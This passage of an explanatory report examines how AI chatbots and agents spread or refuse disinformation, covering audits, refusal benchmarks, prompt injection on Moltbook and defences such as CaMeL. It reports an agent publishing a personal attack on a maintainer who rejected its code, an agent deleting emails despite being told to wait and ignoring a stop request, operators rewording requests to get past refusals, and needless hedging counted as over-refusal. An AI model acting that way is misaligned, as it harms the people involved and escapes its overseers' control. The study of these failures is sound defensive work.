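In the Harvard journal's study, all 34 links to Pravda sites appeared in answers to the ten questions about obscure details, and none in answers to the three about claims that major news outlets had widely debunked. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the links to data voids, subjects on which a search finds little reliable coverage, rather than to successful grooming. Lawfare describes a similar pattern. When NewsGuard asked chatbots about the Russian massacre of civilians in Bucha, which the press had covered heavily, all but the Chinese model DeepSeek identified it correctly.

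But data voids and deliberate seeding are compatible explanations. Seeding should work best in a data void, where a false article has little competition. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, while Pravda copies almost everything. That is a reasonable argument about the owners' intentions, but the newspaper faces the same risk whatever they intended. On a subject as obscure as a small-town hospital closure, its agent might find one false article and no correction.

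The 5% figure is also less precise than one would expect from 416 answers. There were only 13 questions, and three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same answers each time. Replacing a few questions could have changed the result considerably.

### Chatbots that search the web

Web search gives chatbots access to both corrections and new falsehoods. The Decoder reports that in NewsGuard's tests of ten chatbots on false claims in the news, the share of responses repeating a claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. The share that debunked the claim must therefore have risen too, from 51% to 65%. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the false share rose less, from 26% to 35%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) likewise reports that web access and fewer refusals improved some answers but led to more falsehoods in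 others.

Results have since varied with the test. In January, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. In July, NPR and NewsGuard tested six popular chatbots on 15 recent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran. They asked neutral and leading questions but left out the kind of prompts a propagandist would write. The chatbots fully debunked about three-quarters of the falsehoods.

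NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood, and a chatbot's answer as a failure if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. So a newspaper would not necessarily be safer if it replaced its agent with a person using a search engine.

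A chatbot's answers also depend on which sources its search finds. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. NewsGuard asked Microsoft's Copilot about the same petition, and Copilot cited an article from a network of fake news sites reportedly controlled by the Chinese government.

Chatbots can also make mistakes when their sources are honest. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) tested six chatbots with multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories. More than 70% of the wrong answers arose because the chatbot failed to find the right material or answered from a different source. Adding a false detail to the question reduced accuracy among four leading models from 88–96% to 19–70%. An agent could create the same problem for itself by turning a rumour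 into the search "why is the hospital closing?", which assumes that the rumour is true.

The measured failure rate of chatbots depends heavily on the definition of failure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in a Forum AI study, nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% "failed" when bias and poor choice of sources also counted.

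| Audit | Questions | What counted as failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 Pravda claims, including propagandist's prompts | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, most on obscure details | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 30 neutral or leading questions | Anything short of a full debunking | About 25% |
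| Stanford HAI, February 2026 | BBC news questions with a false detail added | Wrong answer | 30% to 81% |

All of these audits tested answers given to one person, who could read the whole answer and check its sources. People who read what an agent publishes may not be able to do either. When NPR asked Meta AI about a fabricated report that Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, it repeated the story and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. An agent that condensed that answer into a three-line bulletin might leave out the warning.

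### Text planted in what an agent reads

In prompt injection, the outsider plants an instruction instead of a false article. If a web page contained an instruction to announce the hospital's closure, the newspaper's agent might follow it even if the rest of its research contradicted the claim.

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents only that opened in January 2026, made this a risk for many agents at once because they read and answer one another's posts. The security company Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes a flaw that let anyone alter existing posts, which thousands of agents might then read. Wiz confirmed the flaw by changing one post, and Moltbook fixed it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* adds that anyone with an agent's exposed access key could act as that agent.

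Outsiders tried to plant instructions for agents on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites a Simula Research Laboratory analysis that found prompt injection attempts in 2.6% of the site's content. That figure does not show how many agents obeyed the instructions.

A planted falsehood would spread further if agents repeated it to one another. Li measured how quickly features of a post faded in the replies below it. In threads that a person appeared to have started, the half-life was 0.58 levels of reply, so about 30% of the original features would remain after one reply and 9% after two. In threads that agents appeared to have started by themselves, about 38% would remain after one reply. Long chains were also rare, since nearly 94% of comments replied directly to a post.

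This suggests that a falsehood might fade quickly in conversation, though it could last longer than the features Li measured. It could also spread without passing along a chain of agents if many agents read the same post and each repeated it elsewhere. Popularity might help it spread, since *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites evidence that agents shift their content towards whatever attracts votes. To measure the spread directly, researchers would have to show a known false claim to some agents and not to others, then compare how often each group repeated it, and Moltbook provided no such comparison.

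A planted falsehood could persist in an agent's memory. OpenClaw, the software that runs many Moltbook agents, stores an agent's personality and memory in text files that the agent reads at the start of each session and can rewrite. If an agent saved a planted claim or instruction in these files, it would reread it every session until someone deleted it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the software maintainer Scott Shambaugh describes an operator who did not know when important lines had entered such a file. The agent had spent time on Moltbook, but nothing shows that the lines came from there.

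### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

That agent, called MJ Rathbun, had the job of finding and fixing bugs in scientific software. In February 2026 it proposed a small change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library that Shambaugh helps maintain. Shambaugh closed the proposal because matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new contributions and he had set the task aside for beginners. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written criticising Shambaugh (Willison, 2026).

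The post was about 1,100 words long and, according to Shambaugh, contained obvious factual errors. He describes it as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The agent later published an apology, but the original post stayed online.

The operator came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. The operator said they had told the agent to blog often and handle most replies itself, with messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to "stand down". The file also included an instruction not to be an "asshole", and contained no instruction to deceive or harass anyone.

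The activity log supports part of this account. The agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh also argues that the research and long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have produced them by hand. This is good evidence that software wrote and published the post, but not that the software came up with the idea. The operator could have sent the agent a message at any time during those 59 hours, and no public record shows whether they did.

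Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. These are careful guesses by the target of the attack. The operator's account is unverified, and an operator who had ordered the attack would have good reason to deny it. The post's false statements were disinformation only if the operator knowingly ordered them.

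The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no company could see everything the agent did, which would make it harder for any of them to notice a problem. The operator says, however, that this was only a social experiment.

The technology site Ars Technica then added another falsehood by publishing an article about the case with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. It later admitted that they came from AI. Shambaugh suspects that the AI tool could not open his blog, which blocks such tools, and made up plausible quotations instead. Nobody disputes that people were in charge here, yet they published the invented quotations without checking them. Ars Technica withdrew the article and its reporter apologised, whereas MJ Rathbun's operator remained anonymous.

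Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its post. His count was informal, and some commenters may simply have disagreed with matplotlib's policy.

### Who was posting on Moltbook

The same question about human involvement arose on Moltbook, on a much larger scale. Wiz found that only about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. The site also had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI system, so a person could post as one. It is therefore unclear whether machines were acting for themselves, as many people believed, when the agents seemed to found a religion and write manifestos against humanity.

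Li tried to separate agents acting on their own from those that people were prompting. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. Li scored each agent by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence.

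Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six of the themes that attracted the most attention, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

A 44-hour shutdown provided a partial check on the method. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterward, and agents with irregular timing returned first, which suggests that their owners were paying closer attention. This does not show that a person wrote or requested any particular post, and an unreliable computer could also make an agent's timing irregular. Li's other possible signs of human involvement, such as promotional language, had no significant association with timing. Li interprets this as evidence that these signs and timing measure different things, but it also means that the signs do not confirm the classification.

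Li and Wiz establish that human involvement on Moltbook was widespread and that the site's agent count was a poor guide to how many agents acted alone. Li's work classified 54% of agents as "human-influenced", a category that includes real agents that someone prompted. Shambaugh incorrectly cites this figure as the share of Moltbook's activity produced by humans posing as bots.

### How often this happens

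An audit measures how often chatbots fail on the questions its designers chose. To estimate how often they fail in ordinary use, one also needs to know how often such questions come up:

Share of all answers that repeat a falsehood = share of questions that touch on one × failure rate on those questions

Suppose chatbots repeat the falsehood in 25% of their answers to questions about circulating falsehoods. If one question in 1,000 concerns such a falsehood, one answer in 4,000 will repeat it. For an agent that follows local rumours, the share might be one question in 20, and one answer in 80 would then repeat a falsehood. Google made a related objection to NPR's audit, calling its questions "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. That may be true, but the companies hold the records that could show whether it is, and Alyukov and colleagues have asked them to publish summaries of what people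 ask.

A single incident is weak evidence of how often such incidents happen. If the operator told the truth, the Shambaugh case shows that an agent with a fairly mild configuration can publish a personal attack, but the rate would be very different if 1,000 similar agents were running at the time than if a million were. Moltbook's 1.5 million registrations are not a reliable count of agents, since anyone could create them in bulk. No one knows how many similar attacks went unreported, either. Shambaugh learned of his because the agent sent him the link, but someone defamed by an agent on an obscure blog might never find out.

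## Tests of whether models refuse to produce disinformation

A disinformation campaign that uses AI agents needs a language model that will write the false material, so a model's developer can first intervene when the model is asked to write it. Developers train their models to refuse such requests. Several groups have measured how often models refuse to produce disinformation, and the results range from almost always to almost never.

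### How makers train refusal

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. At that stage it will continue a propaganda article just as it would a recipe. The maker then trains it further on example requests. When a request is harmful, the training rewards refusals, and each round adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it becomes more likely to refuse similar requests. When a request is harmless, the training rewards helpful answers, since the model would otherwise learn to refuse everything. The resulting tendency to refuse harmful requests can fail when a request looks unlike the examples.

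Makers of hosted models also use other safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation), classifiers that scan for signs of misuse, and a team of investigators. The system prompt alone can make a large difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September, reports results with and without the system prompt used in the company's consumer app. On harmful requests from 16 policy areas, 94.67% of answers were harmless without the system prompt and 99.53% were harmless with it, a drop of about nine-tenths in failures. In long conversations about elections, however, the system prompt made no clear difference. The model responded appropriately in 90% of them without it and 88% with it, with margins of error of 5 to 6 points.

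### Why disinformation is harder to refuse than weapons advice

A reporter and a deceiver may ask a model for the same story about a hospital closure, whereas instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them. The model often cannot check whether the closure is real, because a council's decision to close the hospital might be more recent than the model's training data.

Operators can also split a campaign into tasks that look harmless on their own. Anthropic's newest test of influence operations therefore includes tasks such as debugging code, classifying posts and editing copy, with a simulated user who gradually reveals the deceptive purpose.

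In April 2026, Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia published a walkthrough of a seven-day campaign, along with red-teaming results that show how much harder it is to get models to refuse disinformation than other prohibited content. Their software repeatedly sent eight models adversarial prompts seeking misinformation, harmful content such as advice on weapons or drugs, or toxic language. A model's score is the percentage of prompts it answered in breach of policy, so lower is better.

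| Model | Misinformation | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.75% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 17% | 0.25% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 34.25% | 3.75% |
| Mistral Medium | 47.25% | 11.78% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.75% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.25% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.25% | 30.5% |
| Huihui AI model, safeguards removed | 80% | 74.5% |

All eight models did worse on misinformation than on harmful content. Qwen3 almost never gave harmful advice, so its refusal training worked, but it evidently did little against falsehoods. The unmodified DeepSeek-R1 scored on misinformation close to the model without safeguards, but stayed far below it on harmful content. Removing safeguards therefore seems to matter much more for weapons advice than for disinformation. The comparison is loose, though, because Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia do not name the model that Huihui AI altered or give its score before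 the change.

In five of the models, misinformation scores were broken down by subject. War and conflict had the highest score in all five, from 8% for Claude to 95% for the model without safeguards. Politics came second or tied for second, and science and technology had the lowest scores, from 4% to 75%. This may be because people constantly ask for partisan writing about wars and politicians, and most of it is legitimate.

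These numbers warrant some caution. The researchers do not publish their prompts or say how many they used. Plain requests succeeded 12% of the time and the most effective kind of disguised request succeeded 48% of the time, so a different mix would have changed every score. Their conclusion that Western models resist better also fits poorly with Gemini's 71.25%. The makers of most of these models have since replaced them.

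### Health claims and multi-step tasks

A deceiver can also build a chatbot that gives false answers to people who ask it honest questions. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) tried this with five models. They wrote system prompts telling each model to answer health questions falsely, in a scientific tone and with invented references. System prompts serve as a safeguard in the maker's own app, and only developers can set them, according to the University of South Australia (2025). The researchers put ten questions to each chatbot twice, and 88 of the 100 answers were disinformation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta gave false answers every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of 20 cases.

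In November 2025, some of the same researchers tested six consumer chatbots. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026) reports that they sent each chatbot 30 direct and 60 indirect requests for false health claims. ChatGPT and Claude produced no disinformation. Gemini refused all 30 direct requests but complied with 58 of the 60 indirect ones, so a tester who tried only direct requests would have rated it as safe as ChatGPT.

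Microsoft's Copilot complied with 47% of the direct requests, after refusing all of them in 2023. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, while ChatGPT ran on the slightly newer GPT-5.1. Different safeguards around the models may explain part of the difference between the two apps' results, but the test cannot show whether they do because the models also differed. ChatGPT's and Claude's perfect scores do not show that the weakness found in the earlier study is gone, because users of a consumer app do not write its system prompt.

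An agent may do part of a job before it refuses. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) scored how much of each task an agent completed as well as whether it refused. Its 110 malicious tasks each required two to eight tools, such as a search followed by an email. The tools were fake, so the agents' actions had no effect outside the test.

When no one tried to get around the safeguards, refusal rates ranged from 1.1% for Mistral Large 2 to 88.3% for Llama 3.1 405B. A general-purpose attack lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals from 85.2% to 16.7%. On the tasks it no longer refused, the model scored about as well as it did on harmless ones, so the attack did not make it less capable. The models are now old, and disinformation was only one of eleven categories, so the totals are weak evidence about disinformation. Every task was also openly malicious, which makes refusal easier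 than it would be in a campaign made up of ordinary-looking tasks.

### Results for 2026 models

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tests models in a way that is closer to how a propagandist might work. Each week it takes 50 claims from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. The claims must be ones that would do harm if many people believed them and that an automated fact-check has not found true. Each model is asked for social media content in four ways, none of which mentions disinformation or where the claim came from. A model counts as complying if it repeats the claim at full strength or makes it worse. Another model judges the answers, and its verdicts matched human ones 92.3% of the time.

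In July the 17 models complied with between 9.0% and 90.7% of requests. Quelle and colleagues also tested posts about 50 harmless political facts, such as Finland's entry into NATO, and 50 well-documented statements critical of China. The table gives some of the results, including those for one model they have since dropped from the weekly test.

| Model | State-linked claims | Harmless facts | Facts critical of China |
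|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 34% | 96% | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63% | 98% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 91% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% | 98% |

Models complied most with the plainest requests, whereas in the NATO centre's test plain requests got the least compliance, probably because they made the harm obvious. An operator doesn't need to disguise a request that contains no sign of deceit.

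A low figure in the first column can have several causes. Kimi K3's is probably due partly to censorship, because the model complied just as rarely with requests involving true statements critical of China, and its maker's filter blocked 55 of those 200 requests before the model could answer. Models also differ in what they write when they comply. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a post every time, but it weakened the claim in 35% of its answers and never exaggerated one. The three Ministral models, from the French company Mistral, made the claim worse in more than 60% of their answers, often by inventing details. Newer models are not always stricter. Claude Opus 5 complied with 13.2% of requests, compared with about 3% for its predecessor.

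The benchmark tests models only in English. It measures willingness to help a state's campaign, which is broader than willingness to lie because some of the claims are slanted or impossible to verify, and a commentator might have honest reasons to repeat them.

Anthropic's models scored better on tests that the company wrote and graded itself. In April it tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 on 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests about elections, and they responded appropriately to 100% and 99.8% of them. In simulated multi-turn influence operations, the figures were 94% and 90%. These tests also differ from InfoOps Bench because a conversation that gradually reveals a deceptive purpose gives the model more evidence of that purpose than a bare claim does. Even so, Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed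 a limit it had already set. In one influence test, it helped with a campaign's legitimate messaging but declined the work that would have made the accounts look independent.

Anthropic has also tested whether a model will run a whole campaign as an agent. In April, its latest models refused nearly every task when their training and safeguards were in place. With the safeguards off, two of them, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half of the tasks. By September, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range the company associates with running an operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. Anthropic calls that result inconclusive because the audience was simulated and the test may have become too easy to measure further progress. Still, the result suggests that models could now do much of the work of a campaign if they didn't refuse.

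### Refusals in real use

These high scores contrast with the campaigns that Anthropic found on its own service, one of which published almost 9,000 articles. The cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) involved earlier or smaller models than Fable and Mythos. But the requests probably mattered as much as the models, because many of them looked like ordinary editing.

When Claude objected, operators usually found a way to continue. In the Malaysian and Central African campaigns, they softened the wording or changed the form of an accusation. The Central African operator also kept a scheme for scoring staff on political criteria, but gave the criteria neutral names after Claude drew attention to them. In a Russian state-media operation, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the operator told it to remove the warnings and present the claims as confirmed. Nobody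 can calculate a refusal rate from these cases, because an operator who gave up at the first refusal would have left little for investigators to find.

Benchmarks also tend to count single attempts, while a deceiver can keep trying. If a model complied 9% of the time and every attempt were independent, ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.61

61% is too high because real attempts are not independent. A model that refuses a claim once will probably refuse it again. Andriushchenko and colleagues still found that repetition helps an attacker. Running their general-purpose attack five times and keeping the best result raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score on harmful tasks from 65.1% to 79.7%.

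Repeated attempts give classifiers and investigators more chances to notice a deceiver, but he can also take the request to another company's model, and he needs only one that complies. A strict model protects its maker's service and slows him down somewhat, but it does little to reduce the total supply of disinformation while a model such as Ministral 14B complies nine times in ten.

### Why refusal does not bind an open-weight model

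Someone who runs an open-weight model writes the system prompt and can retrain the model to stop refusing, since its refusals exist only in its weights. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia write that methods for removing safeguards are publicly documented and require minimal expertise. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, had the highest refusal rate in *AgentHarm*, but that rate applies only when users leave the model as Meta released it.

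Someone who wants to produce disinformation may not need to remove a model's safeguards. In *InfoOps Bench*, unmodified versions of Llama 4 Maverick, Google's Gemma 4 and the Ministral models, all open-weight, complied with 67% to 91% of the requests.

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that are hard to remove. Some train a model to keep refusing even after it is retrained, but more persistent retraining has tended to defeat this. Others leave dangerous material out of the training data, so an attacker has less to recover. This second method has lasted better in experiments on biological weapons, where the attacker needs specialised knowledge. It offers little protection against disinformation, which requires only the ability to write a convincing story, because developers cannot build a language model without that ability.

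### The cost of refusing too much

A model could avoid all disinformation by refusing to write about politics, but it would then fail many honest users. The figures from *InfoOps Bench* show how serious this failure can be. Suppose that 10,000 people ask for a political post and 100 of them are deceivers, whose requests resemble the benchmark's state-linked claims, while everyone else's resemble its harmless facts.

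| Model | Deceivers it stops | Honest users who do not get the post they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 66 | 396 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91 | 2,970 |

Haiku stops 25 more deceivers but fails 2,574 more honest users, about 100 for each extra deceiver stopped. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm one deceptive post does, and the persuasion experiments suggest that most do very little harm.

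The measured rate of over-refusal depends on how it is defined. Anthropic found that Opus 5, without a system prompt, refused 0.09% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. In *InfoOps Bench*, the same model wrote a full-strength post for 70% of harmless facts. Both can be true because a hedged or lecturing answer falls below full strength without being a refusal. Quelle and colleagues explain that Haiku lost marks for adding unrequested advice about journalism ethics. Users can delete such advice, so the table overstates the harm to some honest users.

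Excessive refusals would most hurt novelists, satirists, reporters and researchers, whose work can require convincing falsehoods. A novelist may want a character who believes that vaccines cause autism. Modi and colleagues did not include harmless stories in their 2026 test, so ChatGPT's and Claude's perfect records do not show whether either would refuse to help that novelist. A model could instead withhold only the part that would deceive people outside the story. When a user asked Mythos 5.1 for a scene in a novel about a deceptive phone call on polling places, it engaged with the scene but left out the script of the call. This approach keeps most of the fiction, though a writer might fairly object that the call was the point of the scene.

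The evidence on satire is indirect. Anthropic's test of political even-handedness includes humorous stories that argue for a position, but the company does not give a separate figure for humour. Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1% of all the prompts in that test, down from 5.1% for Mythos 5. Reporters may need a false claim restated before they can rebut it, and Williams and colleagues could not have tested whether readers recognise AI-written election falsehoods if every model had refused to write them. An exception for reporters and researchers is hard to build into a model, because the model cannot verify who they are and a deceiver can claim the same profession.

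A maker can instead vary the limit by user. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to be more conservative with people it has flagged as potentially high risk. The company describes this as a measure for dual-use risks, which arise from knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses. But the approach also suits disinformation well, because an account's history may reveal more about intent than the text of a request does. The approach depends on the maker recognising the user, and the Bangladeshi operator who rotated through 29 accounts would have started each one with no history.

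## Controls built into the agent

A model can refuse a harmful request only if something about the request looks harmful. The program around the model can restrict the agent whether or not the request looks harmful. It determines which tools the model can use, what the agent remembers and whether its output reaches the public, so an honest operator can limit the damage even when the model is wrong or an outsider has manipulated it. These limits are good at preventing unwanted actions but much worse at preventing false statements, because writing is usually part of the agent's job.

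### A planted page in the newsroom

Suppose the town newspaper's agent is drafting its nightly bulletin and reads a page where an outsider has falsely written that the council voted to close the hospital. The outsider has also added an instruction for AI agents to post the news immediately. The table shows what each control would do about the instruction, and what it would do about the false report if there were no instruction.

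| Control | Failure it prevents | Planted instruction to post | False report with no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (only the access a task needs) | A misled agent uses powers it never needed | The agent has no password, so it cannot post | Enters the draft |
| Human approval before publishing | Something goes out that nobody has read | The editor can reject the post | Passes unless the editor checks the facts |
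| Separation of trusted instructions from untrusted text | The agent takes orders from what it reads | The agent treats the instruction as text | Enters the draft as ordinary material |
| Memory checks | One bad page affects every later session | May keep it from becoming a standing order | Looks like any other fact |
| Source checks | The agent relies on one unreliable page | No direct effect | Fails the check if no other source has it |
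| Rate limits | A fault repeats at high speed | The agent can post once, not a hundred times | One post still passes |
| Logs | Nobody can tell what went wrong | Show which page caused the post | Show which items need correcting |
| A way to stop the agent | A known fault continues | Prevents further posts | No help until someone spots the error |

Limits on an agent's access have to be enforced outside the model. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email and told it to suggest what to delete but do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real one the instruction apparently dropped out of the model's working memory and the agent began deleting emails. Read-only access would have prevented this even after the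 instruction was lost. Yue told the agent to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer it was using. A reliable stop control therefore has to end the program or cancel its access rather than send the model another message.

Only the source check concerns whether the report is true. The newspaper could require confirmation from the council, or from a second outlet that has done its own reporting. An outsider could defeat a simple count of sources by planting the claim on several sites. Requiring confirmation would also delay a true story that only one reporter has.

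### What the cyber agencies advise

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA and four other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK co-wrote in May 2026, recommends most of these controls. It sorts the risks into five groups:

- Privilege: an agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker borrows its identity.
- Design and configuration: the set-up is weak, for example because the system checks permissions only once, at start-up.
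- Behaviour: the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it. An agent told to keep a system running might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structure: a fault spreads between connected agents and tools.
- Accountability: nobody can work out which component caused an error.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to widen their access gradually. Each agent should have its own identity and only the privileges it needs, with credentials that expire when the job is done. Agents should not be able to alter their own logs. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval.

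The agencies say little about false content in this advice, and never use the words "disinformation" or "misinformation". They discuss hallucinations, the confident errors that language models produce, and describe how one agent's invented output might mislead other agents further down a chain. They also warn that a compromised agent could spread "incorrect information" to its peers. Both examples concern harm to the organisation's own systems rather than to outside readers. The actions they list as needing approval are resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. Publishing is not on the list, so a newspaper would have to add it.

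Some of the advice would still help the newspaper. The agencies recommend confirming critical facts against multiple sources, requiring agents to show where the key parts of an answer came from, and logging what they retrieved. They also suggest having redundant agents check one another's work. These checks would catch a random error, but if three agents all read the planted page, their agreement is not further evidence that the page is accurate.

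### How CaMeL separates instructions from text

Parameterised queries keep commands apart from data. Their closest equivalent for agents is CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL uses two language models. A privileged model sees the user's request, but not the material the agent reads, and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material but has no tools. Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls. When the plan needs something from a web page, such as a date, the quarantined model extracts it and the interpreter stores it as a value. Because the privileged model never reads the page, nothing on the page can add a step to the plan.

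An attacker might still corrupt a legitimate step, for example by supplying the wrong address for an email that the user wanted to send. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, a security policy written in code checks those records and allows or denies the call.

In the newsroom, the plan might be to search for local news, have the quarantined model summarise each result and save the summaries as a draft. The planted instruction cannot add a posting step, but the summary will still include the page's claim that the hospital is closing, because the quarantined model's task is to summarise the page. A policy could block any text from untrusted pages, but nearly all the text in a bulletin of web news comes from such pages. The newspaper must then either let untrusted text through or ask an editor to approve all of it. CaMeL is better suited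 to bank transfers, because the customer can give the agent the right account number in advance, which nobody can do with news.

CaMeL checks its policies on one tool call at a time, as the plan runs. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it starts. An operator can state a rule such as "nothing goes out before an editor approves it", and software verifies that every possible path through the plan follows it. If any path breaks the rule, the privileged model gets a description of the fault and tries to repair the plan.

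### Measured protection, and its price in completed tasks

AgentDojo, the benchmark researchers most often use to test these defences, simulates an agent's work with office files, Slack messages, bank accounts and travel bookings. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 goals that an attacker might plant in the material the agent reads. Testers measure how many tasks the agent completes and how often it carries out the attacker's goal.

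In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested five defences on the same 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small. In four, the agent's own model writes the rules that software then enforces. The model writes a list of permitted actions in Progent, a map of planned tool calls in IPIGuard, a planned sequence with a checklist in DRIFT, and a program in CaMeL. The fifth, the researchers' own CapLite, derives its rules from the tools' descriptions instead. Before the agent reads outside material, CapLite fixes the list of actions that change anything. It allows an action only if details such as the recipient or amount appear in the user's request.

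| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

Tokens are the units of text a model processes, so the last column is a rough measure of running cost. Across the table, agents with defences that stopped more attacks generally completed fewer tasks. If one task in 100 contains an attack, the averages imply that over 1,000 tasks an agent using CapLite would suffer one or two fewer successful attacks and complete about 310 fewer tasks than an undefended agent. That reduction in attacks would not be worthwhile for a bulletin that an editor reads anyway,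 but it might be for an agent that controls a bank account.

CapLite's perfect score is also weak evidence that it protects against disinformation. Xu and colleagues point out that their design restricts who receives a message and what the message affects, but not its text. One of AgentDojo's planted goals requires no action, only a particular sentence in the agent's final answer. This goal is the most like a planted falsehood, and CapLite does not defend against it. Xu and colleagues excluded its 20 test cases from the attack figures for every defence.

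Agents with these defences fail some tasks because their models are small. In 43% of CapLite's failures without an attack, the model's plan left out a required action. CaMeL relies on the model to write a working program, which one model failed to do in 68% of its runs. But in the two model families that Xu and colleagues compared by size, attacks succeeded more often on larger models, whether the agent used Progent, IPIGuard or no defence.

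Other tests also found that CaMeL's protection reduces the number of tasks it completes. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the SecureClaw design completed 59 with few successful attacks. The loss can be greater on less predictable work. AgentDyn is a benchmark of longer, open-ended tasks, where text from third parties sometimes contains instructions the agent should follow, according to *StepGuard* (2026). *ActGuard* (2026) found that CaMeL blocked every attack on this benchmark but completed no tasks under attack. CaMeL fixes its plan in advance, so it probably cannot accommodate a helpful instruction that appears partway through a task.

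Adding more defences can make an agent much less useful. *DefenseComposer* (2026) found that a stack of four stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 5% of ordinary tasks. With one well-chosen pair, 0.4% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 77.5% of tasks. Defences that work on one kind of agent may also fail on another. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to agents that work through a computer's command line, and neither clearly reduced attacks, although the researchers limit that finding to their own adaptations. Many published defences have also failed adaptive testing, in which testers design attacks against a particular defence.

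### Successors for browsers and computers

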